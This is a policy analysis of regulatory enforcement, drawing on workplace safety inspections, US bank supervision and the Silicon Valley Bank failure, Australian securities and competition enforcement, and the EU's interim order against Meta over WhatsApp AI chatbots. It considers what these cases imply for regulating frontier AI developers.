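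Complying may also pay for itself. Watson compared plants that OSHA fined after surprise inspections with closely matched plants that it inspected but didn't fine. After fines below $100 per worker, employment rose by about 5 per cent relative to unfined plants, and the chance of closure roughly halved. After larger fines, employment fell by about 1 per cent and the chance of closure rose by 70 per cent.

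Watson's explanation is that small fines tend to go with cheap repairs that the plant should have made anyway. Protecting workers from lead, for example, often requires little more than laundering their clothes, and the average fine for lead violations is $12 per worker. Protecting them from the solvent methylene chloride requires expensive ventilation and monitoring, and the average fine is $6,500 per worker. Watson measured business results, not injuries, and OSHA sets fines according to the hazard, so the comparison can't show what would happen if the agency fined the same breach more heavily. But it does suggest that persuasion has a chance with managers who haven't noticed that a safeguard saves money, since they only need to be told. Managers who have correctly worked out that a safeguard loses money will probably need a credible threat.

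### Advice by itself

A Norwegian trial came closer to testing persuasion directly. *Effects of the Labor Inspection Authority's regulatory tools on physician-certified sick leave* (Garshol, Knardahl and colleagues, 2024) studied home-care services in 96 municipalities. Some received ordinary inspections, after which inspectors listed the changes needed to avoid sanctions. Others sent managers and staff representatives to a workshop where inspectors gave advice, and the rest received neither.

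Neither inspections nor workshops had a statistically significant effect on sick leave or on how healthy employees said they were. The trial might have missed real effects of both, so it doesn't show that advice is as good as enforcement. Only 42 per cent of employees answered the first questionnaire, two-thirds of those later dropped out, and the pandemic began during the follow-up. The employees' work was also unusual for this literature. Back pain and stress build up slowly and have many causes, and the inspectors visited the services' offices but not the homes where staff lifted patients.

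### Publicity as a sanction

Inspecting one firm would do more good if other firms took notice, but by default they may not. The Institute for Work & Health, the Canadian research centre behind the Tompa review, summarised an earlier review as finding only "limited to mixed evidence" that the threat of inspections and penalties prevents injuries. This is a problem for the enforcement pyramid, which depends on firms believing in penalties they have not yet received.

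Employers may find the threat of enforcement too easy to ignore. OSHA carried out 30,273 federal inspections in the 2025 financial year, down from 34,625 the year before. *Apparent Downward Trend in OSHA Enforcement* (Deffebach, Kapoor and Keller, 2026) cites a letter in which Democratic senators say that citations for wilful violations, the most serious kind, were 42 per cent lower from April to September 2025 than in the same months of 2024.

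Publicity can make the threat of penalties more visible. In April 2009, OSHA imposed $73,275 in penalties on a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, and issued a press release describing the violations. The local newspaper ran the story the same day. A month later, OSHA's headquarters told its regional offices to issue a release whenever penalties passed a fixed amount, $40,000 in most regions. OSHA didn't make the cutoff public.

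This cutoff created a natural experiment, because a plant with penalties of $41,000 is probably much like one with $39,000, but only the first would get a press release. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff to study how other workplaces reacted to the press releases, and found that they complied more and had fewer injuries. Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did.

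The figure depends heavily on the method. Johnson's 2017 working paper, also called *Regulation by Shaming*, had put it at "at least 40" inspections. It also reported that violations fell by 73 per cent at workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres of the publicised one. Earlier research had estimated that an inspection reduced violations at the inspected workplace itself by 28 to 48 per cent. Johnson found the improvement only in places with strong unions, which suggests that employers feared what their workers would do with the news. The American Economic Association notes that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers could reduce the effect, though workers can now publicise bad practices on social media.

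Publicity was so effective partly because it reported an official finding, made after OSHA had inspected the plant, cited it and set a fine. Johnson's result therefore supports using publicity to supplement other sanctions, but it is weaker evidence of what a regulator could achieve by criticising firms it has no power to punish.

### What nobody has tested

None of these studies tested the pyramid itself, which would require a regulator to assign some firms to escalating enforcement and others to a fixed response for the same breach, then follow both groups for years. Mischke and colleagues looked for research on warnings, prosecutions and the closure of firms and found none good enough to include. The evidence therefore covers inspections well, fines poorly, and the top of the pyramid hardly at all. Workplace research can't confirm that the distant threat of suspension deters real firms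 as it did the firm in the worked example.

Evidence from workplace safety gives some support to the lower half of the theory, where regulators rely on advice and modest penalties. A visit that combines the two makes workplaces slightly safer, at little or no detectable cost to business. Firms that were not visited may learn nothing from the visit unless someone tells them about it.

### From factories to AI developers

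Part of a frontier AI regulator's job would be easier because it would have only a handful of developers to watch. OSHA reaches so few workplaces because there are about 8 million. An AI regulator with enough expert staff could keep inspectors at every frontier developer all year. But those inspectors would also have to recognise a breach. OSHA's inspectors can see a missing guardrail and check it against nearly 1,000 written standards, while a dangerous ability in an AI model may not show up until someone finds the right way to test for it.

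With so few developers, it would also be very hard to learn whether enforcement worked. Even 13,251 workplaces were not quite enough to establish a 3 per cent fall in injuries. If five developers each had a 1 per cent chance per year of causing a disaster, there would be one every 20 years on average. If inspections cut that risk by 9 per cent, the average wait would lengthen to 22 years, and nobody could detect the change from the record. A 9 per cent cut is worth having when injuries are frequent, but it would be a poor result for disasters because most of the risk would remain.

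The regulator could count smaller failures instead, such as security incidents or failed safety tests. Workplace researchers are wary of such counts when firms keep the records. Levine told Congress that after OSHA imposed multi-million-dollar fines on a few large plants for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s, the injury rates reported by very large factories more than doubled. The rates rose because the factories had started recording more of their injuries. Levine and colleagues avoided this problem by using workers' compensation claims, because inspections give firms no new reason to record those differently. It is hard to think of an equivalent for near misses inside an AI company.

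A developer's incentives may differ from a factory owner's too. Injuries are expensive for employers, so an inspector can often appeal to the owner's self-interest. Levine estimated that an inspection in California saved employers and their insurers between $98,000 and $197,000 over five years. AI developers also gain from fixing faults that drive customers away, and advice may be enough for those. Advice is least likely to work for a safeguard that delays a profitable release and mainly protects strangers, which is more like the ventilation for methylene chloride.

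The firms in the California study had 34 employees on average, so their response to a visit and a fine of a few thousand dollars is weak evidence of how a company worth billions would respond. The findings on publicity might apply better to AI developers, because skilled researchers are hard to replace and their employers have reason to care what they think. But the workers in Johnson's study were reading about dangers to themselves, and the neighbouring employers may not have given OSHA much thought before. AI developers already follow each other's troubles closely, so they would learn less from a press release.

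The workplace findings apply more directly to deployers. If thousands of warehouses use AI to direct robots or set the pace of work, safety inspectors will have many similar sites to visit, injuries to count and familiar rules to enforce. A safety agency could choose by lottery which warehouses to inspect and find out within a few years whether the visits helped.

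## What does financial supervision show about when regulators escalate?

Bank supervisors should be better placed than factory inspectors to see trouble coming and escalate in time, but they can still be slow to act. American law requires them to examine every insured bank at least once every 12 to 18 months, and they assign permanent teams to the largest ones. When Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed in March 2023, its supervisors had been writing to it about weaknesses for five years but had not finished drafting even an informal agreement to fix them.

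### The rungs of American bank supervision

SVB's main federal supervisor was the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. It leaves most daily supervision to 12 regional Reserve Banks, in this case the one in San Francisco. Its enforcement pyramid has four main rungs below closure:

1. A supervisory finding: examiners describe a weakness in writing and tell the bank to correct it. The ordinary kind is a "matter requiring attention", and the urgent kind is a "matter requiring immediate attention".
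2. A rating downgrade: examiners score each bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), both overall and on six components. The components include management, capital and liquidity, which is the bank's ability to pay out cash when customers ask for it.
3. An informal enforcement action: the bank commits itself to specific repairs, usually in a memorandum of understanding. The Federal Reserve generally uses this for banks with an overall rating of 3.
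4. A formal enforcement action: the regulator issues a cease-and-desist order, signs a written agreement with the bank or fines it. This is generally for banks rated 4 or 5.

A downgrade by itself has little effect on a bank, but it gives the supervisor grounds for the next step. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments* explains that the findings are confidential. Memorandums of understanding are confidential too, so bank supervisors give up the publicity that worked so well in workplace safety. They have good reason to, because news that a bank is weak can make depositors withdraw their money and cause the bank to fail.

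### Silicon Valley Bank, 2018 to 2023

SVB served technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets tripled between 2019 and 2021, while those of a typical bank in its peer group grew by a third, according to *Bank Regulation* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. SVB put much of the new money into long-term bonds. About 94 per cent of its deposits were uninsured, so most of its customers' money was at risk if the bank failed.

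Examiners noticed in 2018 that SVB's funding was concentrated and might prove volatile at short notice. In 2020 they found that the bank's stress tests offered no insight into a crisis lasting 30 days or less. They still gave SVB the best possible rating for liquidity. GAO's figures show how little the findings affected the ratings:

| Year | New matters requiring attention | New matters requiring immediate attention | Overall rating | Liquidity rating |
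|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2019 | 14 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2020 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2021 | 14 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 2022 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 2 |

In June 2021, SVB moved into the Federal Reserve's programme for large banks, which gave it a bigger examination team with a liquidity specialist. That August, examiners identified "foundational shortcomings" in its stress tests and emergency funding plan, and issued six findings. A governance review in May 2022 led to three more, all urgent. That month, the examiners also gave SVB seven extra months to deal with an urgent finding from November 2021.

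On 30 June 2022, the San Francisco Reserve Bank lowered Silicon Valley Bank's (SVB's) overall rating from 2 to 3. On 17 August it wrote that it intended to seek a memorandum of understanding. Its staff drafted the memorandum with the Federal Reserve Board in Washington and kept it open while examiners did more work. According to the Federal Reserve's review, which bankregblog quotes in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, the drafting took more than seven months and SVB failed before anyone delivered the memorandum.

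On 8 March 2023, SVB announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on sales of securities and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, about a quarter of all deposits, according to testimony by the head of California's banking regulator, Hewlett (2023). The bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more, and the regulator closed it on 10 March. At that time, SVB had 31 open safety warnings, three times the average for its peers, according to a Federal Reserve statement in the Washington Examiner's *'Unflinching' Fed panel report reveals causes of Silicon Valley Bank's downfall*.

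The memorandum probably would not have saved SVB even if the Federal Reserve had finished it by the autumn. Interest rates had risen sharply by then, so the bonds had already lost much of their value, and a confidential promise to manage risk better would not have restored it. The Federal Reserve would probably have had to escalate in 2021, when SVB could still have sold bonds without a large loss.

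Signature Bank in New York failed two days later, under a different federal supervisor, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Its managers were harder to deal with. FDIC staff told GAO that the managers sometimes reported a problem as fixed when tests showed that it wasn't. A serious finding from 2019 about emergency funding was still unresolved when the bank closed. On 11 March 2023, one day before the failure, the FDIC downgraded Signature's overall rating and announced that it intended to take formal action.

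The FDIC first estimated the cost of the two failures at $22.5 billion. By November 2024, the estimated net loss to the deposit insurance fund was $3.2 billion. Most of the difference probably comes from a law that requires the FDIC to recover the cost of protecting uninsured depositors by charging other banks.

### Why the supervisors hesitated

In *Bank Supervision* (2024), GAO partly blamed the Federal Reserve's procedures. Examiners had to weigh ten factors before recommending enforcement, including the number of open findings and how much they mattered to the bank's safety. But the procedures included no threshold for the number of findings and no criteria for which ones were important. SVB had 17 open findings at the end of 2019, three of them about liquidity or risk management, and an examiner could have read the guidance as supporting either enforcement or holding off.

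Federal Reserve officials replied that examiners need discretion to deal with each bank's circumstances and with new risks. In response, GAO cited a report by the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, that recommends using fixed rules as a minimum and discretion for whatever the rules miss. That seems sensible, but vague guidance can't fully explain why the SVB examiners didn't escalate in time, since most of those GAO interviewed said that the procedures were clear and easy to apply.

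SVB's cooperation made escalation harder to justify. Its managers sent in plans that examiners usually considered reasonable, and the bank began replacing its chair and chief risk officer. Responsive regulation tells a regulator to escalate when a firm won't comply, but SVB mostly agreed to comply and was then slow to do it. An AI developer could do the same, answering every letter politely while continuing to release models whose risks it could not control. A regulator that judged the developer by its attitude would see little reason to escalate.

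The Federal Reserve's 2023 review of its own conduct added a political reason, which was that supervisors did not want to seem to be imposing large-bank standards early, given what policymakers had told them. Congress had relaxed the rules for banks of SVB's size in 2018.

The consulting firm Starling gave a different account in 2026. Its first review, commissioned by the Federal Reserve, found that examiners thought it personally safer to do nothing than to risk acting wrongly (Once, 2026, *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act*). The second found that staff had taken substantial action, but that it failed because the Board and the Reserve Banks shared responsibility and authority. *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the four people who had led supervision disagreed about the job's powers. Three described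 it as an executive position, and the fourth described a more federal arrangement.

Starling's conclusions warrant some caution. The Federal Reserve did not release the full first report. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators had already questioned the choice of Starling because of the firm's apparent connections to Randal Quarles, who led supervision at the Federal Reserve when it relaxed its rules in 2019. The first review cleared Quarles and found that the relaxation had not caused the delays. But when the San Francisco Reserve Bank planned its 2021 liquidity review, it listed the lighter rules as one reason it had done so little work on liquidity before. The relaxation probably contributed to the late start, even if it explains less of what happened in 2022.

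The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has a firmer policy, under which a bank with an overall rating of 3 will likely face formal enforcement. A second GAO report from 2024, also called *Bank Supervision*, describes this policy and finds that the office generally follows its procedures. Under that policy, SVB's downgrade in June 2022 would probably have led straight to a formal order.

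### Prompt corrective action

American banking law also contains an automatic trigger, a rule that requires regulators to act once a bank crosses a measured threshold. Congress created it in 1991 after a wave of bank failures, because regulators had often waited too long. Under this system, called prompt corrective action, regulators place each bank in one of five categories according to its capital, the part of its funding that belongs to shareholders and absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. As capital falls, the regulator must impose increasingly severe measures. It can make the bank dismiss directors, for example, and the authority that chartered the bank can close it if capital becomes critically low.

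Prompt corrective action did not require any intervention at SVB. At the end of 2022, the parent company's main capital ratio was 12 per cent, above the average for banks of similar size. Signature's ratio was 10 per cent.

A bank can report strong capital when it has almost none left. Take, as a simplified example, a bank with assets of 100, including 50 in ten-year bonds that pay 1.5 per cent interest. It owes depositors 90, so its capital is 10. If market interest rates rise to 4 per cent, new bonds pay more than the old ones, whose market value falls by about a fifth, to roughly 40. If the bank had to sell them, its assets would be worth only 90 and its capital would be zero. But a bank that plans to keep its bonds until they mature can record them at about what it paid, so its reported capital, which is the figure the trigger uses, is still 10.

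Silicon Valley Bank's (SVB's) unrealised losses exceeded its capital, according to Starling's first review, as described in the Times of Oman's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026). The losses did not matter much to depositors until SVB had to sell the assets, when they suddenly became important.

GAO had warned in 2011 that capital often falls only after other signs of trouble have appeared. It recommended that regulators also consider triggers tied to unsafe practices, and has since suggested that interest rate risk, concentrated assets and poor management could be measures. The regulators set up a working group and raised the capital thresholds in 2013, but did not add other triggers. The Federal Reserve was part of the group, yet its officials later told GAO that they had not carefully considered the advantages and disadvantages of adding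 them.

FDIC officials told GAO that extra triggers would cost little and help banks avoid the mistakes behind the recent failures. They also worried that measures chosen after one crisis might be irrelevant to the next, and that the public might see the triggers as restrictions on lending. The first worry is more serious. A trigger based on rapid growth or uninsured deposits would have caught SVB, but the right measure is much easier to choose after the bank has failed.

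The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Federal Reserve to write rules for intervening early at large banking companies, using forward-looking measures as well as capital. The Federal Reserve proposed a rule but never finished it, and says that other regulations serve much of the same purpose. In March 2024, GAO asked Congress to require triggers based on something other than capital, but it reports that Congress had not acted by February 2026.

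The FDIC has tried a simpler approach based on time. Since August 2023, its examiners have had to consider enforcement whenever a serious finding is repeated or still uncorrected at the end of an examination cycle. An examiner who decides against it must explain why in writing. GAO thinks this rule would have led examiners to consider enforcement against Signature Bank as early as 2019, although it could not have guaranteed that they would pursue it.

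A deadline of this kind doesn't depend on anyone predicting what the next crisis will look like. That could be useful for frontier AI, where regulators have far fewer past failures to base a threshold on. But examiners must first have found the weakness and written it down, as they had at both banks.

### What the Federal Reserve has changed

The Federal Reserve accepted GAO's advice to make its escalation procedures clearer. More than two years later, on 7 August 2026, its staff told GAO that they were still evaluating the procedures. In the meantime, the Fed has changed much of the rest of its supervision, and several of the changes make it harder for examiners to escalate.

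*Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Aiken and Williams, 2025), a memo to Federal Reserve staff, tells examiners to concentrate on material financial risks instead of procedures and paperwork, and to raise lesser weaknesses as non-binding observations. If a bank's internal audit department has a satisfactory rating, examiners should rely on it to confirm that the bank has fixed a problem. Michelle Bowman, who has led the Federal Reserve's supervision since 2025, said the aim was to sharpen its focus, not narrow it. Governor Michael Barr, her predecessor, cautioned against narrowing oversight, according to Orrick's *Fed issues new supervisory principles* (2025).

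An update in May 2026 raised the standards of proof. Examiners now need evidence of "a significant probability of significant harm" to a bank's finances, or of significant harm already done, before they issue a finding on safety grounds. To take enforcement action over an unsafe practice, they must show an "abnormal probability of abnormal harm", where "abnormal" means substantially higher than significant. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026), a law firm's commentary that welcomes the changes, calls this "quite a high standard".

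SVB's record gives Bowman's approach some support. Of the 68 findings GAO counted between 2018 and the bank's failure, only 15 concerned liquidity or risk management. If examiners had spent less time on the other 53, they might have pressed harder on the problems that caused the bank to fail.

But the same record shows a danger in the new principles. In 2022, SVB scored 2 on five of the six components and 3 only on management. Its overall rating still fell to 3, which made enforcement possible. The 2025 memo tells examiners not to give management more weight than the other components. Under that instruction, they would have found it harder to justify SVB's only downgrade unless they had also marked down its liquidity or interest-rate exposure.

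The May 2026 update also describes a rule the Federal Reserve is developing that could have caught SVB's losses. The rule would count a loss as significant harm if it left the bank less than well capitalised when its assets were valued at market prices. This would deal with the accounting problem that made prompt corrective action ineffective. It would help examiners justify a finding but would not require them to make one.

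The Federal Reserve responded more directly to Starling's reviews by requiring examination teams to send the heads of supervision a monthly report on every matter where they were unsure whether to act. Berry (2026), in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*, reports that the Federal Reserve is reorganising supervision into five regions, each with one leader, and plans to raise the size at which banks face tougher standards. Bowman has also cut the supervision division in Washington by about 30 per cent. Clearer authority should help examiners who hesitate because they don't know who decides, but fewer people will be available to follow up what they report.

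### Does closer supervision make banks safer?

People study SVB only because it failed, so it is an unrepresentative case. When a bank fixes a weakness after a confidential finding, outsiders never hear about it. Supervision looks better in broader studies.

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares similar banks that received different amounts of attention from Federal Reserve supervisors. Each Reserve Bank gives most attention to the largest banks in its own district, so a medium-sized bank gets closer supervision in a district of small banks than in a district of very large ones. The more closely supervised banks had less risky loans and steadier earnings than similar banks elsewhere, and they did not grow more slowly or make less profit.

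*The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) studies a drop in supervision that began in 1983, when a regional office that supervised savings institutions moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas and lost most of its supervisory staff. Examinations became less frequent. The institutions in that region grew faster and took more risk than comparable ones elsewhere, and more of them failed. The move was not a response to the institutions' condition, so this is fairly strong evidence that the drop in supervision caused these outcomes.

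There is also some evidence that more severe enforcement works. *Formal Enforcement Actions and Bank Behavior* (Delis, Staikouras and Tsoumas, 2017) examined sanctions on American banks between 2000 and 2010 and found that banks tended to reduce their riskier assets and bad loans after regulators took formal action over their safety. This evidence is weaker, because a bank in serious trouble may cut its risks whether or not a regulator punishes it.

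These results fit the workplace lotteries, in which inspections also reduced harm on average. They are weaker evidence about timing. Bad loans usually take years to ruin a bank, so even a slow supervisor may still do some good, whereas SVB lost a quarter of its deposits in a day.

### Australia and "why not litigate?"

American supervisors hesitated over risks that had not yet caused losses. Australia's securities regulator was slow to punish large banks for harm they had already done. A royal commission led by Kenneth Hayne, a former High Court judge, investigated misconduct in the financial industry in 2018 and reported in February 2019. It heard that financial firms had charged customers for advice they never gave, in some cases after the customers had died.

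Hayne's interim report said that the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) rarely took banks to court over misconduct. It usually negotiated with the bank, sometimes at length, over compensation, a small penalty or even the wording of a press release. The penalties meant little to a large bank. In a settlement, the bank often admitted only that ASIC had reasonable concerns about its conduct. The regulator responsible for banks' financial soundness had never gone to court.

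The final report recommended that ASIC begin by asking whether a court should decide the consequences of a breach, and said that infringement notices, which work much like parking tickets, would rarely suit large companies except for administrative failings. Hayne did not want ASIC to sue over every breach, but he thought it should need a reason to stay out of court. Ayres and Braithwaite start from nearly the opposite position, that a regulator should need a reason to go to court.

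ASIC had already adopted the slogan "why not litigate?" in October 2018, and it set up a separate enforcement office the following year. In its best-known test in court, ASIC accused Westpac, one of Australia's four largest banks, of approving home loans without properly checking whether customers could afford them. The two sides agreed on a A$35 million penalty, but in November 2018 a judge refused to approve it because the agreement did not make clear how Westpac had broken the law. ASIC went to trial and lost in 2019, then lost its appeal in 2020.

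In August 2021, the Australian government told ASIC to support the economic recovery from the pandemic. Under a new chair, ASIC dropped the slogan and said it would use its full range of powers. The policy had lasted less than three years, too short a time to judge whether it changed how banks behaved.

ASIC still took some cases to court. In September 2025, ANZ, another of the four largest banks, agreed to ask a court to approve penalties of A$240 million for failings that included its handling of a government bond sale and of customers' accounts. Yet a year earlier, a Senate committee had concluded that ASIC was still failing to investigate and enforce the law properly, and had recommended splitting it in two.

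## What does competition enforcement show about large firms that resist?

Hayne criticised Australia's securities regulator for negotiating with banks when it could have taken them to court. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the competition regulator, had already taken a tough approach to big companies in the 1990s. It won most of its cases and made powerful enemies. More recently, the European Commission used competition law to act within months against a large technology company in a dispute about AI chatbots.

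### The compliance trap

A cartel is a secret agreement between competitors to fix prices or share out customers. Australia banned most such agreements in 1974, but many managers had grown up thinking of them as ordinary business. Allan Fels, who chaired the ACCC, Australia's competition regulator, until 2003, set out to change that view with court cases and extensive publicity.

Christine Parker's *The “Compliance” Trap* (2006) examined four of the ACCC's cartel cases, in freight, concrete, electrical transformers and fire protection. She interviewed ACCC staff, the business people involved and their lawyers. She chose cases that all sides considered successes, yet the penalties still looked too small. The transformer cartel's estimated profits were more than twice its penalties, and the fire protection cartel's were more than 50 times its penalties. The fire protection cartel had raised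 prices by 5 to 15 per cent for 15 years in an industry worth A$50 million a year, so customers overpaid by roughly A$40 million to A$110 million.

Larger fines would not have solved the problem, because many members of the fire protection cartel were small businesses that could not have paid them. Scholars call this the "deterrence trap". A fine big enough to deter a firm may be more than the firm can pay, and imposing it then harms employees and creditors for something they didn't do.

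The ACCC got round this by making enforcement itself unpleasant. It publicised its cases, pursued individual managers as well as companies, and usually refused to settle unless the company admitted breaking the law. The freight company TNT settled in a single afternoon for A$6 million, after the ACCC first suggested A$23 million. One company insider told Parker that weekly newspaper stories may have done more than legal costs to make the company settle. But TNT then announced that it had withdrawn its defence "purely for commercial reasons" and accepted no guilt.

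Other companies were angrier. The chairman of the oil company Caltex called Fels's methods "unfair, unjust and immoral". Even firms that cooperated could end up resentful. Robert Wilson, who ran a family transformer business, helped the ACCC from the day it contacted him. He admitted knowing the cartel was illegal, but said he had joined to save jobs after his workforce fell from 350 to 190. Fels told the press that the cartel had raised the price everyone paid for electricity. The ACCC had given the court no evidence of that, and Wilson publicly denied cheating his customers.

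Parker calls the regulator's dilemma the "compliance trap". Modest fines don't change behaviour, so the regulator adds moral pressure. If politicians and the public don't agree that the conduct is seriously wrong, firms see this pressure as unfair. They may become less committed to obeying the law, and the biggest firms lobby the government to weaken the regulator. If the regulator softens its approach to avoid that, firms have little reason to comply. She argues that no enforcement technique can get a regulator out of the trap, because the problem is a lack of political support.

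The ACCC's history fits this argument only partly. Lawyers told Parker that companies were asking for much more preventive advice, and managers described a generational change in attitudes to competition law. The government also accepted a recommendation to make cartels a crime, which would have been almost unthinkable 20 or 30 years earlier. Fels believed that publicity won over the public and small businesses and so protected the ACCC from lobbying behind closed doors. If he was right, a regulator can help build the support it needs. But his successor, Graeme Samuel, promised "no trial by media" when he took over, which suggests that the complaints had some effect.

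The ACCC may also have made things worse by skipping the bottom of the pyramid. It was officially committed to responsive regulation, but lawyers complained that it often began investigations with a compulsory demand for evidence when it could have telephoned. Trying dialogue first is supposed to make later coercion seem fairer, but an informal call also gives a cartel time to destroy documents. A regulator investigating what an AI developer knew about a model before its release would face much the same choice.

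Being too soft is also politically risky. Regulatory Frontlines notes that if an accident follows gentle enforcement, critics may blame the regulator and push it to become much stricter, which can quickly destroy the trust it has built with firms.

### A test on large businesses

Interviews about four cases can't show how most firms react. Between mid-2004 and mid-2005, Parker and the political scientist Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen surveyed 2,321 of Australia's largest businesses, including 273 that had been targets of ACCC enforcement in the previous seven years. They received 999 usable responses, a rate of 43 per cent. Most came from senior executives, company lawyers or compliance managers.

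Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, used the survey to test two versions of the theory, tit-for-tat and "restorative justice", which puts more weight on respectful discussion of the harm and how to repair it. They asked firms how the ACCC had reacted to them during an investigation and how the firms had reacted in turn.

The study found little evidence that tit-for-tat was happening. Where it did happen, a little evidence suggested that it improved firms' behaviour, but none suggested that it improved their attitudes. The restorative version had clearer effects on attitudes but no detectable effect on behaviour.

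This result is awkward for the enforcement pyramid, which is supposed to influence both. The ACCC had a stated policy of escalating and a reputation for toughness, yet firms seldom recognised the pattern the theory describes. Its staff may not have followed the policy, or firms may not have noticed that they did. Either would weaken the threat of escalation.

The same survey gives some support for combining strength with fairness. In *The Fels Effect*, Parker and Nielsen (2011) sorted 898 of the firms into three groups by how they saw the ACCC, then compared the groups' attitudes and "compliance management", the practical steps managers took to keep the business within the law.

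| How firms saw the ACCC | Share of firms | Compliance management | Attitudes to compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening, but inflexible and unfair | 46% | Baseline | Baseline |
| Fair, but not much of a threat | 35% | Lower | No better |
| Both strong and fair | 19% | About the same as baseline | Better |

Firms that found the ACCC fair but unthreatening did less to comply than firms that feared it, and their attitudes were no better. Being seen as fair seems to have helped the regulator very little by itself. Fewer than one firm in five saw it as both strong and fair. Those firms felt a greater duty to obey the law and were less inclined to look for ways around it.

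These results are associations, and they rest entirely on firms' reports about themselves. A well-run company may both comply more and think better of its regulator. A firm's resources predicted its compliance management better than its opinion of the ACCC did. Companies with more resources did more to comply but were also more inclined to resist the regulator, possibly because they employed more lawyers. Frontier AI developers are rich and well advised, so a regulator should probably expect both large compliance departments and hard-fought court cases.

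The survey also found that businesses' opinions of the ACCC were fairly positive overall and had mostly improved among those that had dealt with it directly, which makes the angry chief executives look less typical. This is less reassuring for frontier AI, where one or two hostile firms would make up much of the industry and would probably have access to ministers.

### Why ordinary cases take years

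If a large firm's conduct is driving rivals out of business, it may be enough for the firm to prolong the case until they have gone, even if it eventually loses.

The European Commission enforces EU competition law. To show that a company has abused a dominant position, officials must define the market it competes in, establish that it dominates that market, and explain why its conduct is abusive. They set out their case in a statement of objections, to which the company has a right to reply. If the Commission decides against it, the company can appeal to the EU's courts. The Commission has no legal deadline for finishing an investigation. *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU's Competition Law* (Kirkwood, 2026) cites a review for the Commission's competition department that put the average length of infringement investigations at almost four years.

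The Google Shopping case took much longer. The Commission opened it in 2010, over Google's treatment of rival price-comparison services in its search results, and reached a decision in 2017. Google challenged the decision, and the Court of Justice upheld it in 2024, 14 years after the investigation began. A price-comparison site that had lost its visitors in 2010 would probably have closed before the case ended.

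Interim measures are meant to deal with this problem. They are binding orders that the Commission can make before it finishes an investigation, to prevent harm that could not be undone. Kirkwood explains that they have to pass three tests:

- There is an infringement "at first sight", meaning that the evidence so far points to one even though the investigation is unfinished.
- The matter is urgent, because competition could suffer serious and irreparable harm in the meantime.
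- The order is proportionate, once the Commission has weighed the interests on each side.

The EU's courts recognised the power in 1980, and a 2003 regulation put it into law. Before the WhatsApp case, the Commission had used it only once under that regulation, against the chipmaker Broadcom. The Straits Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026) dates that order to 2019. The main obstacle is the second test. A lawyer and a Commission case manager were among those who told the Commission's reviewers that "serious and irreparable" harm was too hard to prove. Officials must predict what will happen to a market, and a company with good economists can usually offer a different prediction.

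### WhatsApp and rival AI assistants

Meta owns WhatsApp and makes an AI assistant, Meta AI. Businesses can connect their systems to WhatsApp, mostly to answer customers, and AI companies had used this connection to let people chat with their assistants. OpenAI reported that 50 million people used ChatGPT this way. On 15 October 2025, Meta introduced a policy that banned other companies' general-purpose assistants from the service, leaving only its own.

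| Date | Event | Days since the ban |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2025 | Meta introduces the ban | 0 |
| 4 December 2025 | The Commission opens an investigation | 50 |
| Early February 2026 | The Commission sends formal objections and says it may impose interim measures | Just under 120 |
| 4 March 2026 | Meta readmits rival assistants, for a fee | 140 |
| 15 April 2026 | The Commission sends further objections, aimed at the fee | 182 |
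| 9 June 2026 | The Commission orders Meta to restore free access | 237 |

The Commission took 187 days from opening its investigation of Meta to making the order, roughly an eighth of the average time for a full case. It still has to finish the investigation and decide whether Meta broke the law.

In *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), the European Commission explains how it applied the test. It concluded that WhatsApp had, at first sight, dominated consumer messaging in Europe since at least January 2023, and that Meta had apparently abused this position by closing off a service it had built for outside companies and previously kept open to them. The Commission thought the matter urgent because the market for AI assistants was still taking shape, and small companies might not get another chance to challenge large ones.

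Meta's offer in March looks like the partial compliance that an enforcement pyramid often produces. The formal objections led Meta only to replace the ban with a fee. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, said the fee was "not economically sustainable for competitors", and the Commission treated it as equivalent to the ban and had to prepare new objections. The order came 97 days after Meta's offer, so more than half of the 187 days fell after Meta changed its terms. Some of that time would probably have been necessary anyway, but a firm that keeps adjusting its conduct can make a regulator redo part of its work.

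In February, Meta said the Commission was wrong to think of WhatsApp as a key way for chatbots to reach people. In June, it said it would appeal the order, which it called "regulatory overreach" that let OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid service for free. Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, quotes Meta's complaint that European businesses that pay for the service would be subsidising these large companies. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the full decision also rejects Meta's argument that technical pressures justified keeping rival assistants out.

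The complaint about OpenAI has some merit. OpenAI has its own app and website and would survive without WhatsApp, so it is an odd company to benefit from an order meant to protect weaker competitors. But a new company with no audience might depend much more on an app that people already have on their phones. The Commission also had to consider that Meta both owned WhatsApp and competed with the companies it was charging.

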